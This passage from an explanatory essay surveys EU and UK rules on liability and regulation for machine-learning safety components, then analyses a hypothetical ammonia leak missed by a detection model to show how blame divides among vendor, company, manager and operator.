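The Machinery Regulation has rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body must assess these components before they are sold. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, which could help investigators establish what a model did before an accident. "Self-evolving"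 clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers one that no longer learns.

EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, points out that the Machinery Regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full, but European standards for AI under the regulation are not yet available. Manufacturers will have to show that they meet the requirements without an agreed method for doing so.

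The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one when the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules answer much of Matthias's worry about compensation, because an injured person does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the model's error.

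The directive allows people, but not businesses, to claim compensation. A neighbour with burned lungs can claim, but the company has to rely on its contract with the vendor for damage to its plant.

| European rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed uses, such as safety components in gas supply | 2 December 2027 |
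| AI Act duties for AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

### What the regulators say

Safety regulators have mostly applied their existing principles to AI. Havtil, which regulates safety in Norway's offshore industry, made AI its main issue for 2025. Havtil's *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* (2024) states that AI can reduce or increase risk, that industries exposed to major accidents are particularly vulnerable, and that management is ultimately responsible for using AI properly.

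HSE expects companies to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. For a report described in HSE Review (2025), HSE collected around 250 case studies of AI in regulated industries, including uses in maintenance, safety management and the control of process plant. Survey respondents worried about excessive reliance on AI, loss of skill, and systems that fail to alert operators. The number of cases shows that HSE is dealing with equipment already in use or development, but it does not measure how often any of these problems has occurred.

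The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets safety goals and expects each licensed company to show how it meets them, whatever technology it uses. ONR published its approach to AI in April 2024 and a joint paper with the Canadian and American nuclear regulators that September. Adelard's more detailed proposals are non-binding advice to ONR.

None of these regulators treats the model as a responsible party. Their approach depends on companies knowing what they have bought. However, *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources, found that organisations buying or using AI tools frequently lack the information they need for a meaningful risk assessment. Such a company can demand the information or refuse to buy. If it buys without it, it will find it hard to prove later that it took all necessary measures.

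### A missed leak during start-up

A hypothetical accident at the ammonia unit shows how these responsibilities relate to each other. The company has bought a model that warns of leaks. While the unit is starting up, a flange begins to leak half a kilogram of ammonia a second, and the model gives no warning. The nearest gas detector has been out of service for four days. The unit's manager allowed this because he thought the model covered the same area.

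After five minutes, the operator notices a slight fall in pressure. The company's procedure requires her to phone the manager before a shutdown if the model shows no leak, and he does not answer. She shuts the unit down 40 minutes later, when a neighbour calls about the smell. The delay has released another

40 × 60 × 0.5 = 1,200 kilograms

of ammonia, and two neighbours are in hospital. Page 60 of the vendor's manual mentions that nobody has tested the model during start-ups.

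| | Task | Answerable for | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Building and testing the model | Leaving start-ups untested and mentioning it only on page 60 | Compensation, if the model was defective |
| Company | Keeping the site safe | Buying the model without asking about start-ups, and writing the phone rule | Prosecution and compensation |
| Manager | Deciding whether the unit may run without the detector | Treating the model as a replacement for it | Prosecution in some countries |
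| Operator | Watching the unit and stopping it | What she did after she noticed the pressure fall | Probably little, if she followed the procedure |

The **vendor** can point out that no detector catches everything. If it had advertised a recall of 95% and this miss was one of the other 5%, the model might not be defective. But every plant has start-ups, so customers could reasonably expect the model to work during them, or expect a prominent warning that it might not. If a court in the EU finds the model defective under the new directive, the vendor cannot reduce what it owes the neighbours by arguing that the operator was slow.

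The company has the weakest excuse, because it could have asked how the vendor had tested the model without understanding the model's inner workings. Under Seveso III it would have to show that it had taken all necessary measures, and in a British court that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The latter would be hard to show, since replacing a gas detector or deleting a sentence from a procedure takes little money or effort.

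The manager could not have stopped the leak while he was away from his phone, but that does not excuse him, because he had four days to have the detector repaired or postpone the start-up. He would be less to blame if the company had told him that the model could replace the detector. In Britain, every employee has a legal duty to take reasonable care for others, and senior officers can themselves be guilty of an offence if their neglect causes the company to break the law.

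The operator is the most likely to take more than her share of the blame, because she was in the control room and the log shows that she did not press the button for 40 minutes. The company could apply the substitution test by giving 12 other operators the same readings and procedure in a simulator. If ten of them also wait, the company has little reason to blame her, but if ten shut the unit down within five minutes, it is fair to ask why she didn't.

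If the vendor had tested the model during start-ups, seen it fail and left the results out of the manual, much of the blame would move from the company to the vendor. If the detector had been working and the operator had silenced its alarm without checking, she would bear more of it. In the accident as described, the company could dismiss her, but the next operator would work under the same phone rule.
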